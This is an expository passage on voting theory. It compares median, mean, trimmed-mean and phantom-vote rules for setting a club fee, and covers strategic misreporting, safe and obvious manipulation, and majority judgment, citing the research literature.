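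A club can make honesty a weakly dominant strategy again by changing what happens when the number of ballots is even. If it announces the rule in advance, members don't need to know the turnout, because honesty will be best whether the number is odd or even. But each such change has a drawback. Müller and Puppe note, citing Moulin, that with an even number of voters, no strategy-proof rule that leaves nothing to chance can both treat all voters alike and be neutral between outcomes.

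The simplest fix is to take the lower of the two middle reports instead of averaging them. With six members, this is the third-lowest report. For any one member, the option set runs from the second-lowest to the third-lowest of the other five reports, and a report within that range becomes the fee. The proof for an odd number of voters then applies with the ends of that range as *a* and *b*. In the club, the fee is 50, and it stays 50 if the member who wants 60 reports 70.

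Taking the upper middle report works for the same reason and gives 60. The choice between the lower and upper middle reports favours either those who want low fees or those who want high ones, so the club should make it before anyone knows who will benefit.

Members who use polling software should also check which convention it follows. In *Less Wrong Polls in Comments*, a forum discussion of a new polling feature, a user saw a mean of 43.5 and a median of 75 after two votes and called this mathematically impossible. Another user replied that with votes of 12 and 75, reporting the upper one as the median was accepted practice in computer science. But the programmer then found that the software was counting the latest vote twice.

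Always taking the lower report can also leave only one member voting, if voting takes some effort and members know what the others want. Suppose the member who wants 20 is the only one to vote. If one other member joins in, the lower of the two reports is still 20, so no single member has a reason to join. Müller and Puppe prove that under any strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike and whose result always changes when everyone raises their report, exactly one person votes in equilibrium, someone whose preferred number is the lowest or the highest. The proof assumes that people stay away whenever their vote would not change the outcome, which is probably too pessimistic for a club whose members also vote out of habit or duty.

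A fair draw between the two middle reports avoids both the bias and, if voting takes little time or effort, the problem of turnout. The others' median *m* is always one of the two middle reports, so the draw selects it half the time, whatever the voter reports. Otherwise, the draw selects the voter's own report or, if that is too extreme, *m*'s neighbour on the same side. An honest report gives the voter the best available result in that case. With honest reports, the club's fee is 50 or 60 with equal probability. If the member who wants 60 reports 70, the fee is 50 or 70 with equal probability, which is worse for that member. The drawback is that a coin toss decides the fee, and some members may dislike this more than they dislike strategic voting.

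The club can also add one fixed vote, the simplest use of what theorists call phantom votes. Six ballots and a fixed vote make seven numbers, so there is a single median, and the original proof applies because no member can alter the fixed vote. If the fixed vote is 50, honest voting produces a fee of 50, the same fee Müller and Puppe predict under the averaged rule when members vote strategically in coordinated groups.

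A fixed vote of 0 has the same effect as taking the lower middle report, and a fixed vote of 100 has the same effect as taking the upper one. A number in between, such as last year's dues, is less one-sided, but it can keep the fee the same when everyone wants a change. If three members want less than 45 and three want more than 50, a fixed vote of 50 gives a fee of 50, and the fee stays at 50 even if all six raise their reports by 5.

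The treasurer must choose the fixed vote before seeing the ballots. If the treasurer waits and then picks the number halfway between the two middle reports, this is averaging again, and the member who wants 60 again has a reason to report 70.

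## Averages, trimmed averages and phantom votes

The mean, the averaged median and the ordinary median differ only in how many reports the treasurer averages. With five members, the mean uses all five reports and the median uses one. With six, the averaged median uses the middle two. The treasurer can also choose a rule in between, such as dropping the highest and lowest of five reports and averaging the other three. Of these rules, only the ordinary median makes honesty each member's best choice whatever the other members report. Adding fixed votes to the median produces a large family of other rules with the same guarantee, and one of them comes surprisingly close to the mean.

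### The best report under the mean

Suppose *n* members vote, and the reports of everyone except one member add up to *S*. If that member reports *r*, the fee is (*r* + *S*) / *n*. Setting this equal to the member's peak and solving for *r* gives the best report:

*n* × peak − *S*.

For the club member who wants 60, this is 5 × 60 − 200, or 100. If the formula gives a number above 100 or below 0, the member cannot get exactly the fee they want and does best to report 100 or 0.

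The formula contains *S*, so the member has to guess it. Someone who overestimates *S* by 40 will report 40 too little, and the average will land 8 below their peak, a fifth of the error. But a rough guess is often enough. For the member who wants 60, the best report is 100 whenever the other four average 50 or less, and 0 whenever they average 75 or more. The member who wants 100 doesn't need to guess, because 100 is always their best report.

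In a large group, a voter needs to know the others' average even less precisely. With 100 members, someone who wants 60 should report 0 or 100 unless the others' average is between about 59.6 and 60.6. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) gives an example in which 50 voters want a project to get half of a budget and another 50 want it to get everything. The mean is 75 per cent. If one of the first 50 reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 74.5 per cent. This gain is tiny, but the voter runs little risk of exaggerating in the wrong direction.

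### When everyone exaggerates

If every voter follows the formula, most of them report one end of the scale or the other. In *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (2011), Renault and Trannoy describe the resulting Nash equilibrium, in which everyone who wants more than the outcome reports the maximum and everyone who wants less reports the minimum. Only a voter whose preferred number is exactly the outcome may report something in between, so there is at most one such voter if no two voters prefer the same number.

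In the club, the equilibrium reports are 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, and the fee is 50. The member who wants 50 happens to report honestly. If they wanted 45, they would have to report 25 to get it.

In a large group, if 40 per cent of the members report 100 and the rest report 0, the mean is 40. This is an equilibrium if those 40 per cent want a fee above 40 and the others want less. More generally, the equilibrium fee is the number *y* for which *y* per cent of the members want more than *y*. There is at most one such number, because fewer members want more than *y* as *y* rises.

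The mean therefore has a single equilibrium outcome, which is an advantage over the median. If all five members report 100 under the mean, the member who wants 20 can alone bring the fee down to 80. Renault and Trannoy note that the mean's equilibrium is also always a *strong equilibrium*, meaning that no group of voters can change their reports together in a way that makes all of them better off.

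Renault and Trannoy had found in earlier work that, in a large population, the outcome approaches the same number whether or not voters know each other's peaks. This addresses the concern that it might be unrealistic to assume voters know the peaks well enough to reach that number.

They also see signs of such behaviour in a French training tax. Firms must pay the tax but can choose which schools and training programmes receive it, so the money is in effect divided according to the mean of the firms' choices, weighted by how much each firm pays. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution, as the theory predicts, although a small firm may also just want to fill in the form once.

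### Why dropping the extremes does not help

Trimming is a popular response to exaggeration. Some sports trim judges' scores, and the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR averaged the submitted figures after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. The idea is that nobody will bother to send an extreme report if the organizer will throw it away.

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) show in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* that this is mistaken. One of their examples has five voters, whose peaks would be 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on the club's scale. Suppose the second club's treasurer drops the lowest and highest reports. If everyone is honest, the remaining reports are 15, 25 and 65, and the fee is their average, 35.

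The member who wants 25 can do better by reporting 0. The treasurer drops only one low report, so the 0 is dropped and the 5 now counts towards the average. The remaining reports are 5, 15 and 65, which makes the fee 28.3.

The exaggeration can then spread. The member who wants 5 had no reason to report 0 while the treasurer was dropping their report, but now that the 5 counts, reporting 0 lowers the fee further, to 26.7. Louis and colleagues acknowledge that trimming can weaken the most extreme voters' temptation to exaggerate as long as the others are moderate. Trimming also limits what one person can do alone. If the others are honest, the member who wants 25 cannot push the fee below 28.3, whereas under the untrimmed mean they could lower it from 39 to 34 by reporting 0.

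The formula for the mean needs only a small change to cover trimming. Let *k* be the number of reports left after trimming. Whatever the voter reports, *k* − 1 of the others' reports always stay in the average. The best report is therefore

*k* × peak − the sum of those *k* − 1 reports.

As with the averaged median, reporting a number beyond the nearest report that the treasurer would otherwise drop makes no further difference. For the member who wants 25, the two reports that always stay are 15 and 65, so the formula gives 75 − 80, or −5, and any report from 0 to 5 has the same effect. With six members and two reports left, the formula is the same as for the averaged median, 2 × peak − *m*. Trimming removes the need to guess only when it leaves a single report, because there is then nothing to subtract and the best report is the peak.

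### What trimming does to the outcome

Louis and colleagues look for strong equilibria to predict what happens when everyone is strategic. Nash equilibrium alone rules out almost no fee here because, as under the median, it is an equilibrium for all the members to report the same fee, whatever that fee is.

Their theorem covers an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. A strong equilibrium always exists, and all strong equilibria give the same outcome. Unless the treasurer trims all the way to the median, everyone who wants more than this outcome reports the maximum and everyone who wants less reports the minimum. In the second club, the results are:

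| Rule | Fee if all are honest | Reports in strong equilibrium | Fee in strong equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 40 |
| Mean after dropping one report at each end | 35 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 33.3 |
| Median | 25 | 0, 0, 25, 100, 100 | 25 |

The reports in the first two rows are identical, so trimming has not led anyone to report a more moderate number. It has only changed the fee, because the treasurer now averages 0, 0 and 100 instead of all five reports. Under the median, honest reports would also be a strong equilibrium, with the same fee.

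Louis and colleagues prove that when voters are strategic, more trimming never moves the outcome further from the median peak or closer to the middle of the scale. This need not hold when voters are honest. If the peaks are 0, 0, 30, 36 and 100, honest voting gives a fee of 33.2 under the mean, 22 with one report dropped at each end, and 30 under the median. With strategic voting, the fee falls from 36 to 33.3 to 30. An organizer who trims to get a more moderate result may therefore get a less moderate one.

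Whether this is bad depends on what the organizer wants. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), the published version of the paper, finds that trimming helps voters on average but hurts the worst-off voter. In the second club, switching from the mean to the median cuts the average distance between the fee and a member's peak from 29 to 26, but the member who wants 85 is then 60 away from the fee instead of 45.

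The prediction depends on voters being able to coordinate, at least tacitly. Louis and colleagues found somewhat less exaggeration in the laboratory than the theory predicts, but most votes were still at the extremes under both the mean and the trimmed mean.

### Moulin's phantoms

Dropping the highest and lowest reports removes the incentive to misreport only if it leaves just the median, but adding fixed votes, called phantom votes, and taking the median allows many more strategy-proof rules. Moulin identified all the rules that meet three conditions when voters have single-peaked preferences: the outcome depends only on the voters' peaks, it doesn't depend on who submitted which report, and no voter can gain by misreporting. As Massó and Moreno de Barreda state the theorem, a rule for *n* voters meets these conditions if and only if there are *n* + 1 phantom votes such that the outcome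 is always the median of the phantom votes and the voters' reports.

The reports and phantoms together make an odd number of votes, so every such rule is strategy-proof for the same reason as the median with one fixed vote. More surprisingly, there are no other rules of this kind. Under a strategy-proof rule, moving a report that is below the outcome down to 0, or one that is above it up to 100, leaves the outcome unchanged. If the outcome is not one of the reports, we can therefore move every report to one end of the scale without changing the outcome, which can then depend only on how many reports are at 100. With five voters, that number ranges from 0 to 5, so the rule can produce only six outcomes in this way, and these are the six phantoms.

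The first condition is necessary. Suppose a club holds a simple majority vote between dues of 0 and dues of 100. No member can gain by voting for the option they like less, and all votes count equally. But no set of phantoms reproduces this rule, because the result depends on how members rank 0 and 100, and a member whose preferred number is 40 might rank either one higher. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves versions of the theorem for any set of points on a line, so it also applies to a club that only allows multiples of ten.

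If the rule must also be efficient, one phantom has to be at 0 and another at 100. These two cancel out, leaving *n* − 1 phantoms, or four for a club of five. Members of the original club want 20, 30, 50, 60 and 100. Suppose last year's fee was 40 and the treasurer places the four phantoms at 0, 40, 40 and 100. The nine votes in order are 0, 20, 30, 40, 40, 50, 60, 100 and 100. The median is 40, so the fee stays the same, although three of the five members want to raise it.

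### Where to put the phantoms

For the fee in this example to rise above 40, at least five of the nine votes must be above 40. One phantom, at 100, already is, so four members must be too. By the same reasoning, four members must want less than 40 before the fee can fall. In this way, the phantoms determine how many members have to agree on a change:

| Four phantoms | Fee in the club | Effect |
|---|---|---|
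| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 50 | The ordinary median: three members can raise or lower the fee |
| 0, 40, 40, 100 | 40 | The fee leaves 40 only if four members want to move it the same way |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | The fee leaves 40 only if all five do |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | The lowest peak wins |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | The highest peak wins |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | Higher fees need more supporters |

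Phantoms at 40, last year's fee, favour the status quo. Phantoms at 50 would favour the centre of the scale, and phantoms at one end favour whoever is most extreme in that direction. Honesty remains a voter's best choice in every case, so the club can't use strategy-proofness to choose between these placements.

A club willing to give up efficiency can also use the two phantoms that normally cancel out. If it moves them from 0 and 100 to 20 and 80 and keeps the other four between those numbers, the fee will never be below 20 or above 80, even if everyone wants it to be. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) point out the extreme case in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*. If all *n* + 1 phantoms are at the midpoint, they outnumber the voters, so the outcome is always the midpoint, however people vote.

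### Evenly spaced phantoms

The last row of the table, with phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, is the *uniform-phantom median*. Under this rule, the fee can exceed 20 only if at least two members want more than 20, 40 only if at least three want more than 40, 60 only if at least four want more than 60, and 80 only if all five want more than 80.

Jennings and colleagues give an equivalent formula. On a scale from 0 to 100, the result is the highest number *y* such that at least *y* per cent of voters report *y* or more. In the club, 60 per cent report 50 or more, but only 40 per cent report more than 50, so the fee is 50.

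This is also the fee that strategic members reach under the mean. Renault and Trannoy show that the equilibrium outcome of the mean is always the median of the voters' true peaks and *n* − 1 evenly spaced numbers. As in Yamamura's more general result, these numbers are the outcomes the rule gives when some members report 100 and the rest report 0. With two of five members at 100, for example, the mean is 40. In the second club, with peaks of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85, the strategic fee under the mean is 40. The uniform-phantom median of honest reports is also 40, and members can reach it without guessing anything about each other.

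Trimmed averages also fit this pattern. If the treasurer drops one report at each end, strategic voting leads to the same fee as honest voting with phantoms at 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. Dropping two at each end corresponds to phantoms at 0, 0, 100 and 100, which is the ordinary median. As the treasurer drops more reports, the phantoms move further from the middle of the scale and do less to keep the fee there.

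Freeman and colleagues arrive at the uniform-phantom median from a concern about fairness. In their example, 100 voters want to give a whole budget to one project and 99 want to give it all to another, and the median gives everything to the first. They would prefer a *proportional* rule: if each voter wants the whole budget to go to one project, each project's share of the money equals its share of the voters. For two projects, they prove that the uniform-phantom median is the only proportional rule that is strategy-proof, treats voters alike and changes continuously with the reports. When all reports are at 0 or 100, the outcome is one of the phantoms, so proportionality fixes the position of every phantom.

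Jennings and colleagues show that if the rule has to work for any number of voters, proportionality and strategy-proofness are enough, and the last two requirements are unnecessary. They add that nobody can gain by not voting under this rule, and that if two separate groups would each choose the same number, the combined group will choose it too.

They also compare strategy-proof rules by the sum of the squared distances between the outcome and the voters' peaks. If each peak is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, independently of the others, the uniform-phantom median has the lowest expected sum. The ordinary median minimizes the sum of the unsquared distances. Squaring gives more weight to large distances, so the choice between the two rules depends partly on whether it is worse to leave one voter very unhappy or several voters slightly unhappy.

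The result of Caragiannis and colleagues may be more relevant to a club that would like to use the mean but doesn't trust its members to be honest. They prove that the uniform-phantom median never differs from the mean of the reports by more than a quarter of the scale, and that no other strategy-proof rule has a better worst case. If half the members want 0 and half want 50, the mean is 25 and the uniform-phantom median is 50, so the difference can reach that limit. The ordinary median can be much further from the mean. If just over half the members want 0 and the rest want 100, the median is 0, while the mean is nearly 50.

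A drawback of evenly spaced phantoms is that the fee depends on the ends of the scale, as it does under the averaged median when voters are strategic. Raising the maximum report to 200 moves the phantoms to 40, 80, 120 and 160 and increases the fee in the original club from 50 to 60.

### The case for the mean

Defenders of the mean think the outcome should depend on how much people disagree. If the member of the second club who wants 85 switches to 30, the mean of the honest votes falls from 39 to 28, but the median stays at 25. Renault and Trannoy formalize this idea with an axiom that the outcome should stay the same if one voter's peak rises by some amount and another's falls by the same amount. They show that the equally weighted mean is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and adopts any number all voters agree on.

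Another argument for averaging is that it gives minorities some influence. If three members want dues of 0 and two want 100, the median is 0, as it would be if the two had not voted. The mean is 40, and nobody has any reason to exaggerate because all five are already at the ends of the scale. The forum post *Democracy beyond majoritarianism* similarly recommends averaging in parliaments because it gives every member some power.

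Renault and Trannoy (2005) make this more precise in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*. A change of voting rule protects a minority, in their sense, if it brings the outcome closer to the minority's median peak. When people vote strategically, switching from majority voting to the mean does this if the minority is large enough or if the majority's choice is bad enough for the minority. They add in their 2011 paper that in a large population whose average peak is 50, the mean under strategic voting must be between about 29 and 71, whereas the median could be anywhere on the scale.

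However, strategic averaging can give a minority too much influence. In one of Renault and Trannoy's examples, 60 per cent of the voters have peaks spread evenly between 0 and 40, and the other 40 per cent all want 40. The average peak is 28 and the median is about 33, but the strategic mean is 40, exactly what the minority wants. Those who want 40 can exaggerate by 60, by reporting 100, while those who want less can exaggerate by at most 40 because they cannot report less than 0.

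Renault and Trannoy argue that economists should compare the outcomes that rules lead to, and not reject a rule just because people can manipulate it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't favour the mean over the uniform-phantom median, which gives the same outcome when everyone is strategic. The mean is easier to explain, and it gives the true average if everyone is honest. It is least attractive when only some members are honest. In the second club, if the two members who want 65 and 85 both report 100 while the other three are honest, the mean rises from 39 to 49. The uniform-phantom median is 40 whether or not those two exaggerate.

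## Voters whose preferences have more than one peak

Honesty is guaranteed to be best under the median only if preferences are single-peaked, which is implausible for some decisions. Suppose the club of five must decide what share of the cost of a footbridge to pay, from 0 to 100 per cent. One member wants the club to pay for the whole bridge. Their second choice is for it to pay nothing, and they like a half-built bridge least. This member's preferences have one peak at 100 and another at 0, with the lowest point at 50.

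If the other four report 0, 0, 50 and 80, an honest report of 100 gives a median of 50, the half-built bridge. If the member reports 0 instead, the median is 0, which they prefer.

The dominance proof fails here at a single step. The member's option set runs from 0 to 50, and an honest report produces 50, the end nearer their peak. That would be the best available outcome if their preferences were single-peaked, but this member prefers 0.

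The rest of the proof still holds. Whenever the option set contains 100, an honest report gives the member 100, so they can gain by misreporting only when the set doesn't contain their favourite outcome. Whether they prefer 60 to 80 also doesn't matter in this vote, because they can't bring about either.

### When the misreport is safe

This member's best report depends heavily on what the others are likely to report, which a voter with single-peaked preferences can ignore. If the others had reported 0, 0, 100 and 100, an honest report would have secured the whole bridge, and a report of 0 would have lost it.

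A *safe manipulation* is a misreport that, given what the voter knows, can help and cannot hurt compared with reporting the truth. Suppose the member knows only that two of the others will report 0. The member can then guarantee a result of 0 by also reporting 0. If the member reports honestly, the result is the lower of the two unknown reports. When both of those are 100, the member gets the bridge by being honest and loses it by misreporting, so the misreport isn't safe.

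Now suppose the member also knows that a third person will report 50. An honest report can no longer produce a median above 50, while a report of 0 still guarantees a median of 0. The member prefers 0 to every other number up to 50, so misreporting can't hurt, and it helps unless the last member also reports 0.

The same holds without the two zeros. If the three known reports were 30, 40 and 50, an honest report would give a result between 40 and 50, and a report of 0 would give one between 30 and 40. The member would again be at least as well off reporting 0, since they prefer smaller sums below 50. In both cases, three reports below 100 make full funding impossible, so the member loses nothing by giving up on it.

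A member who is willing to take a risk can misreport with less knowledge of the other reports. Suppose they value the whole bridge at 10, no bridge at 4 and a half-built one at 0. They know that two others will report 0, and they expect that the remaining two will either both report 100 or have 50 as their lower report. Reporting 0 guarantees the member a value of 4, while reporting honestly has an expected value of 10 times the chance that both report 100. Misreporting therefore has the higher expected value if that chance is below 40 per cent.

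### How many reports a voter must know

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, compare rules by the smallest number of other people's reports that a participant must know before a safe manipulation can become possible. In an auction where the highest bidder pays their own bid, this number is zero. An honest bidder never makes a profit, so bidding slightly less can help and cannot hurt. If the winner instead pays a weighted average of the two highest bids, a bidder has to know every other bid. A strategy-proof rule gets the highest score, the total number of participants, because no amount of knowledge makes a safe manipulation possible.

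In *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, Toshiya Yoshimura calculates this number for medians with phantom votes when voters may have any preferences with a single favourite. With *n* voters and *n* − 1 phantoms, it is

1 + the smaller of the number of phantoms at the bottom of the scale and the number at the top.

With an odd number of voters, the ordinary median has (*n* − 1)/2 phantoms at each end, so the formula gives (*n* + 1)/2, which is three in the club and 51 in a vote of 101 people.

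The bridge example shows why the phantoms at the ends matter. Under the ordinary median, the member gets 100 by reporting it if at least two of the four others also report 100, so three known reports below 100 rule this out. If the phantoms are at 0, 40, 40 and 100, at least three of the others must report 100, so two known lower reports rule it out. If no phantom is at 100, all four others must report 100, so one known lower report rules it out.

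Hartman and colleagues stress that the count describes the best case for the manipulator. Knowing three reports does not help the member if two of them are 100. But the count can also make manipulation look harder than it is, because a voter may not need to know who will report what. In a vote of 1,001 people, the formula gives 501 reports, but the bridge's supporter would need only a reliable opinion poll showing that most of the others want less than 50.

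### Why no similar rule does better

Yoshimura also proves that, with at least three possible outcomes, the count cannot exceed half the number of voters, rounded up, under any rule that asks only for favourites and meets three conditions:

- It treats all voters alike.
- It adopts any outcome that everyone reports.
- It keeps the current outcome if a voter switches their report to that outcome.

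Without all three, a rule can score higher. A dictatorship and a rule that always gives the same outcome are both strategy-proof. Another rule, for the options 0, 1 and 2, adopts a unanimous choice, and otherwise adds up the reports, divides by three and takes the remainder. With four or more voters, a manipulator would have to know every other report, because a single unknown one can change the remainder to any of the three options. But this rule may abandon an outcome because another voter switches to it.

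The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a rule for five members meets the conditions, but knowing three reports is never enough for a safe manipulation. Any three reports must then either settle the outcome or leave every outcome possible. Otherwise, some three reports would rule out some outcomes but leave several others open, and a member whose favourite had been ruled out could safely report a second choice instead.

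Yoshimura next shows that any three members can force any outcome, with at most one exception, by all reporting it. Suppose they can force 0 and 100. If two members report 0 and one reports 100, the other two can still bring about either 0 or 100, so they must be able to bring about every outcome, including 50. A member who switches to reporting the current outcome never changes it, so the other two must be able to get 50 by both reporting 50. The reports 0, 0, 50, 50 and 100 therefore give 50.

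The next step starts from the two reports of 50 and the one of 100. The other two members can get 50 by both reporting 0, as the previous step showed, or 100 by both reporting 100. Every outcome must therefore be possible here too, so they must be able to get 0 by both reporting 0. But these are the same five reports that gave 50, so they cannot also give 0.

With an odd number of voters, the median reaches the limit, and no other placement of the phantoms does. Yoshimura shows that any rule, including one outside that family, also reaches the limit if it treats voters alike, keeps an outcome that gains a supporter and always adopts the choice of a strict majority. One example is choosing the most common report, with a fixed way of breaking ties. This rule therefore matches the median on the count, although even voters with single-peaked preferences can manipulate it. If two members report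 20, two report 60 and the lower figure wins ties, a fifth member who wants 50 can raise the fee from 20 to 60 by reporting 60.

### Why other measures rank the median differently

By another measure, the median is among the most manipulable rules of its kind. In *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, Arribillaga and Massó (2016) compare rules by which preferences could ever let a voter gain from misreporting. They call rule A at least as manipulable as rule B if every preference that allows a gain under B, for some combination of reports, also allows one under A. They chose this measure because voters know their own preferences but often don't know anyone else's.

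For medians with *n* − 1 phantoms, only the lowest and highest phantoms affect which preferences allow a voter to gain by misreporting. The wider the range between them, the more preferences allow a gain. The ordinary median has phantoms at both ends of the scale, so no other placement allows a gain for more preferences. Under the ordinary median, a voter can gain in some vote if, for two outcomes on the same side of their peak, they prefer the one further from it. The others' reports can make those two outcomes the ends of the voter's option set, and an honest report then produces the nearer one.

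Phantoms inside the scale rule out some of these cases. Suppose a member wants dues of 50 and likes lower dues less and less down to 20, but prefers 0 over 10, while liking both less than 20. If the other four members report 0, 0, 10 and 100 under the ordinary median, an honest report sets dues at 10, and a report of 0 sets them at 0. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, dues can fall below 20 only if all five members report less than 20. This member's honest report prevents that, so preferring 0 over 10 never gives them a reason to misreport.

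Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, apply a test under which a manipulation is obvious if its best possible result is better than the best possible result of reporting honestly, or if its worst is better than the worst from reporting honestly. The ordinary median has no obvious manipulations, because the other four members can produce any result no matter what the fifth reports.

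Under the rule that adopts the lowest report, by contrast, the member who wants the whole bridge risks a half-built one by reporting 100, but can guarantee that the club builds nothing by reporting 0. The manipulation is obvious because its worst outcome, 0, is better for the member than 50, the worst outcome of reporting 100. Arribillaga and Bonifacio prove that when the options are separate steps, such as multiples of ten, a median with phantoms has no obvious manipulations if and only if its lowest phantom is on one of the two lowest steps and its highest is on one of the two highest.

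For a club of five that allows multiples of ten, the measures compare as follows:

| Four phantoms | Preferences that can allow a gain | Reports a voter must know | Obvious manipulation by one voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 (ordinary median) | The most | 3 | None |
| 0, 40, 40, 100 | The same as the ordinary median | 2 | None |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | Fewer than the ordinary median | 1 | Possible |
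| 40, 40, 40, 40 | Fewer than with 20, 40, 60, 80 | 1 | Possible |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (lowest report) | Fewer than the ordinary median | 1 | Possible |

The lowest-report rule shows most clearly why the rankings conflict. It limits who can gain by misreporting, because a member who wants 0 always gets it and the others never gain by reporting more than they want. Reporting more changes the result only when honesty would have given them their favourite. But one low report rules out every higher result, so a member who can gain can easily see it. Under the median, the other voters can still produce any result whatever one member reports, so more kinds of voters might gain, but each has to learn more before misreporting is safe.

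Counting the situations in which someone can gain by misreporting is misleading for a similar reason. Suppose dues stay at 40 unless every member writes the same other figure. Yoshimura cites a 2007 result by Maus, Peters and Storcken that, when voters outnumber the options, this kind of rule has the fewest such situations of any rule that asks only for favourites, treats voters alike and can produce every outcome. Yet a member may need to know only one other report to misreport safely. A member who wants 100 and learns that someone else will write 60 knows that 100 is impossible. If they prefer 60 to 40, they can safely write 60 too.

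For a club choosing a rule, the number of reports a voter must know to gain by misreporting seems more useful than the range of preferences that might allow a gain, because a gain that voters can't recognize will seldom affect how they vote. The advantage is smaller in a club whose members discuss the budget for weeks beforehand and know roughly what everyone will write.

### Groups with an obvious gain

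Arribillaga and colleagues extend the best-and-worst-case test to groups, which can guarantee results that individuals can't. The members of a group know each other's preferences but not how outsiders will vote. A joint misreport is obvious if honest voting could lead to a result that every member likes less than anything the misreport could produce. It is also obvious if the misreport could lead to a result that they all like better than anything honest voting could produce.

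Suppose three of the five members like a half-built bridge least of all. Two of them want 100 and the third wants 0. If they vote honestly and both outsiders report 50, the median is 50. If all three report 100, the result is 100 whatever the outsiders do. All three prefer this to a half-built bridge, so the manipulation is obvious. It is not safe for the member who wants 0, though, because if both outsiders report 0, honest votes give 0 and the manipulation gives 100.

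Two members can't do this, because the other three can still produce any result by agreeing on it. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, with an odd number *n* of voters and at least three options, the smallest group with an obvious manipulation of the median is a bare majority, (*n* + 1)/2 members. With four or more options, no placement of phantoms protects against larger groups. Among rules that use only voters' favourites, including those that treat voters unequally, only dictatorships protect against groups of every size.

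### Majorities and the median peak

In the bridge example, the member's misreport does not clearly harm the club. Honest voting gives 50, but three of the five members prefer 0 to 50, including the two whose first choice is 0 and the one whose first choice is 100. Black's result that the median peak defeats every alternative in a majority vote requires single-peaked preferences, and it can fail if even one member lacks them.

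This also limits a newer argument for the median that does not involve strategic voting. Nakada and Yoshimura require a rule to be efficient and *peak-robust*. A peak-robust rule never selects an outcome that, judging only from the voters' peaks, might lose a majority vote to one it leaves out. They also require that replacing only the lowest and highest peaks makes no difference. For an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences, they prove that the median is the only rule that meets these requirements, even among rules that may select several outcomes.

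The organizer in this argument doesn't know how voters rank outcomes other than their peak, but does know that the rankings are single-peaked. Without that assumption, the organizer couldn't infer from the five reports in the bridge example that a majority prefers 0 to 50. Nakada and Yoshimura suggest that their argument may extend to a wider class of preferences, which Barberà and Moreno described in 2011, because the majority winner is still a median peak there. They are less optimistic about extending the strategic argument, because they read a 2023 result by Chatterji and Zeng as tying the strategy-proofness of median rules closely to single-peaked preferences.

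A club that expects members to dislike the middle can instead offer only 0 and 100 on the ballot. The median then becomes an ordinary majority vote, which is strategy-proof whatever the members' preferences. However, a member who wants to pay half, perhaps because the council has offered to pay the rest, cannot vote for that.

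## Voters who care about more than the published number

The member who dislikes half-built bridges has unusual preferences, but they depend only on the number the poll produces. In some polls, voters care about more than that number. They may be using median grades to choose a winner, or pooling what they know to estimate a quantity that none of them can fully observe. Misreporting can then help a voter even if the number of voters is odd and nobody's preferences have two peaks.

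### Grades that choose a winner

In 2006, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed *majority judgment*, a method for electing candidates and ranking competitors. Voters grade every candidate in words, from "Excellent" down to "Inadequate" in an example from Laraki. The candidate with the highest median grade wins. With an even number of voters, the lower of the two middle grades counts as the median. If candidates tie, the organizer removes one copy of the median grade from each of them and compares the new medians, repeating until one is ahead.

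With numbers in place of words, suppose five voters grade candidates A and B from 0 to 100, and one of them honestly thinks that A deserves 60 and B deserves 55:

| Candidate | The other four grades | Honest grade | Median if honest | Medians this voter can bring about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 75, 80 | 60 | 60 | 50 to 75 |
| B | 40, 65, 70, 90 | 55 | 65 | 65 to 70 |

If the voter is honest, B wins 65 to 60, although this voter prefers A. If they give A a grade of 100 instead, A's median rises to 75 and A wins. Any grade above 65 for A would be enough.

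This does not contradict the proof that honesty is best under the median. An honest ballot gives A a median of 60, exactly the grade this voter thinks A deserves, and the exaggeration moves it 15 points away. A voter who wants each candidate to receive the right grade should be honest. But if a voter only wants A to win, all that matters to them is whether A's median beats B's, so their preferences don't peak at 60. The proof covers one number at a time, while the winner depends on a comparison of two. A judge who wants a compatriot to win is in the same position.

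### How much room the voter has

Balinski and Laraki nevertheless maintain in *Majority Judgment* that the method "resists strategic manipulation, elicits honesty". Even voters who care only about the winner have limited ability to change the result by misreporting.

A voter who wants to reverse the result can never move both medians in the direction they want. Suppose the voter prefers A, but B has the higher median. They can raise A's median only if their honest grade for A is no higher than that median. They can lower B's median only if their honest grade for B is at least as high as that median. If both were true, their honest grade for B would be higher than their grade for A, but they prefer A. In the example, the voter can raise A's median but can't bring B's below 65, because their grade for B, 55, is already below that.

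If the candidate with the highest mean grade won, the voter could use both grades to change the result. With honest grades, the means would be 57 for A and 64 for B. Grading A 100 and B 0 would change them to 65 and 53.

Under the median, the voters with the strongest preference between two candidates are often the least able to help their favorite by misreporting. If the medians are 60 for A and 65 for B, a voter who grades A 90 and B 10 cannot raise A's median or lower B's by exaggerating, even though they care much more about the result than someone who grades the candidates 60 and 55.

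Critics reply that this protection is weaker than it looks. *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, an essay on a website that campaigns for electing candidates by mean score, gives an example with a 0-to-9 scale and medians of 6 for Gore and 5 for Bush. A voter who honestly scores Gore 8 and Bush 4 gains nothing by exaggerating. But by exaggerating, a voter whose honest scores are 8 and 7 can lower Bush's median, and one whose honest scores are 4 and 3 can raise Gore's. By the essay's estimate, about half the voters in a tight two-candidate race have a reason to exaggerate. The others lose nothing by it, and voters can't be sure which half they are in, so they may all exaggerate.

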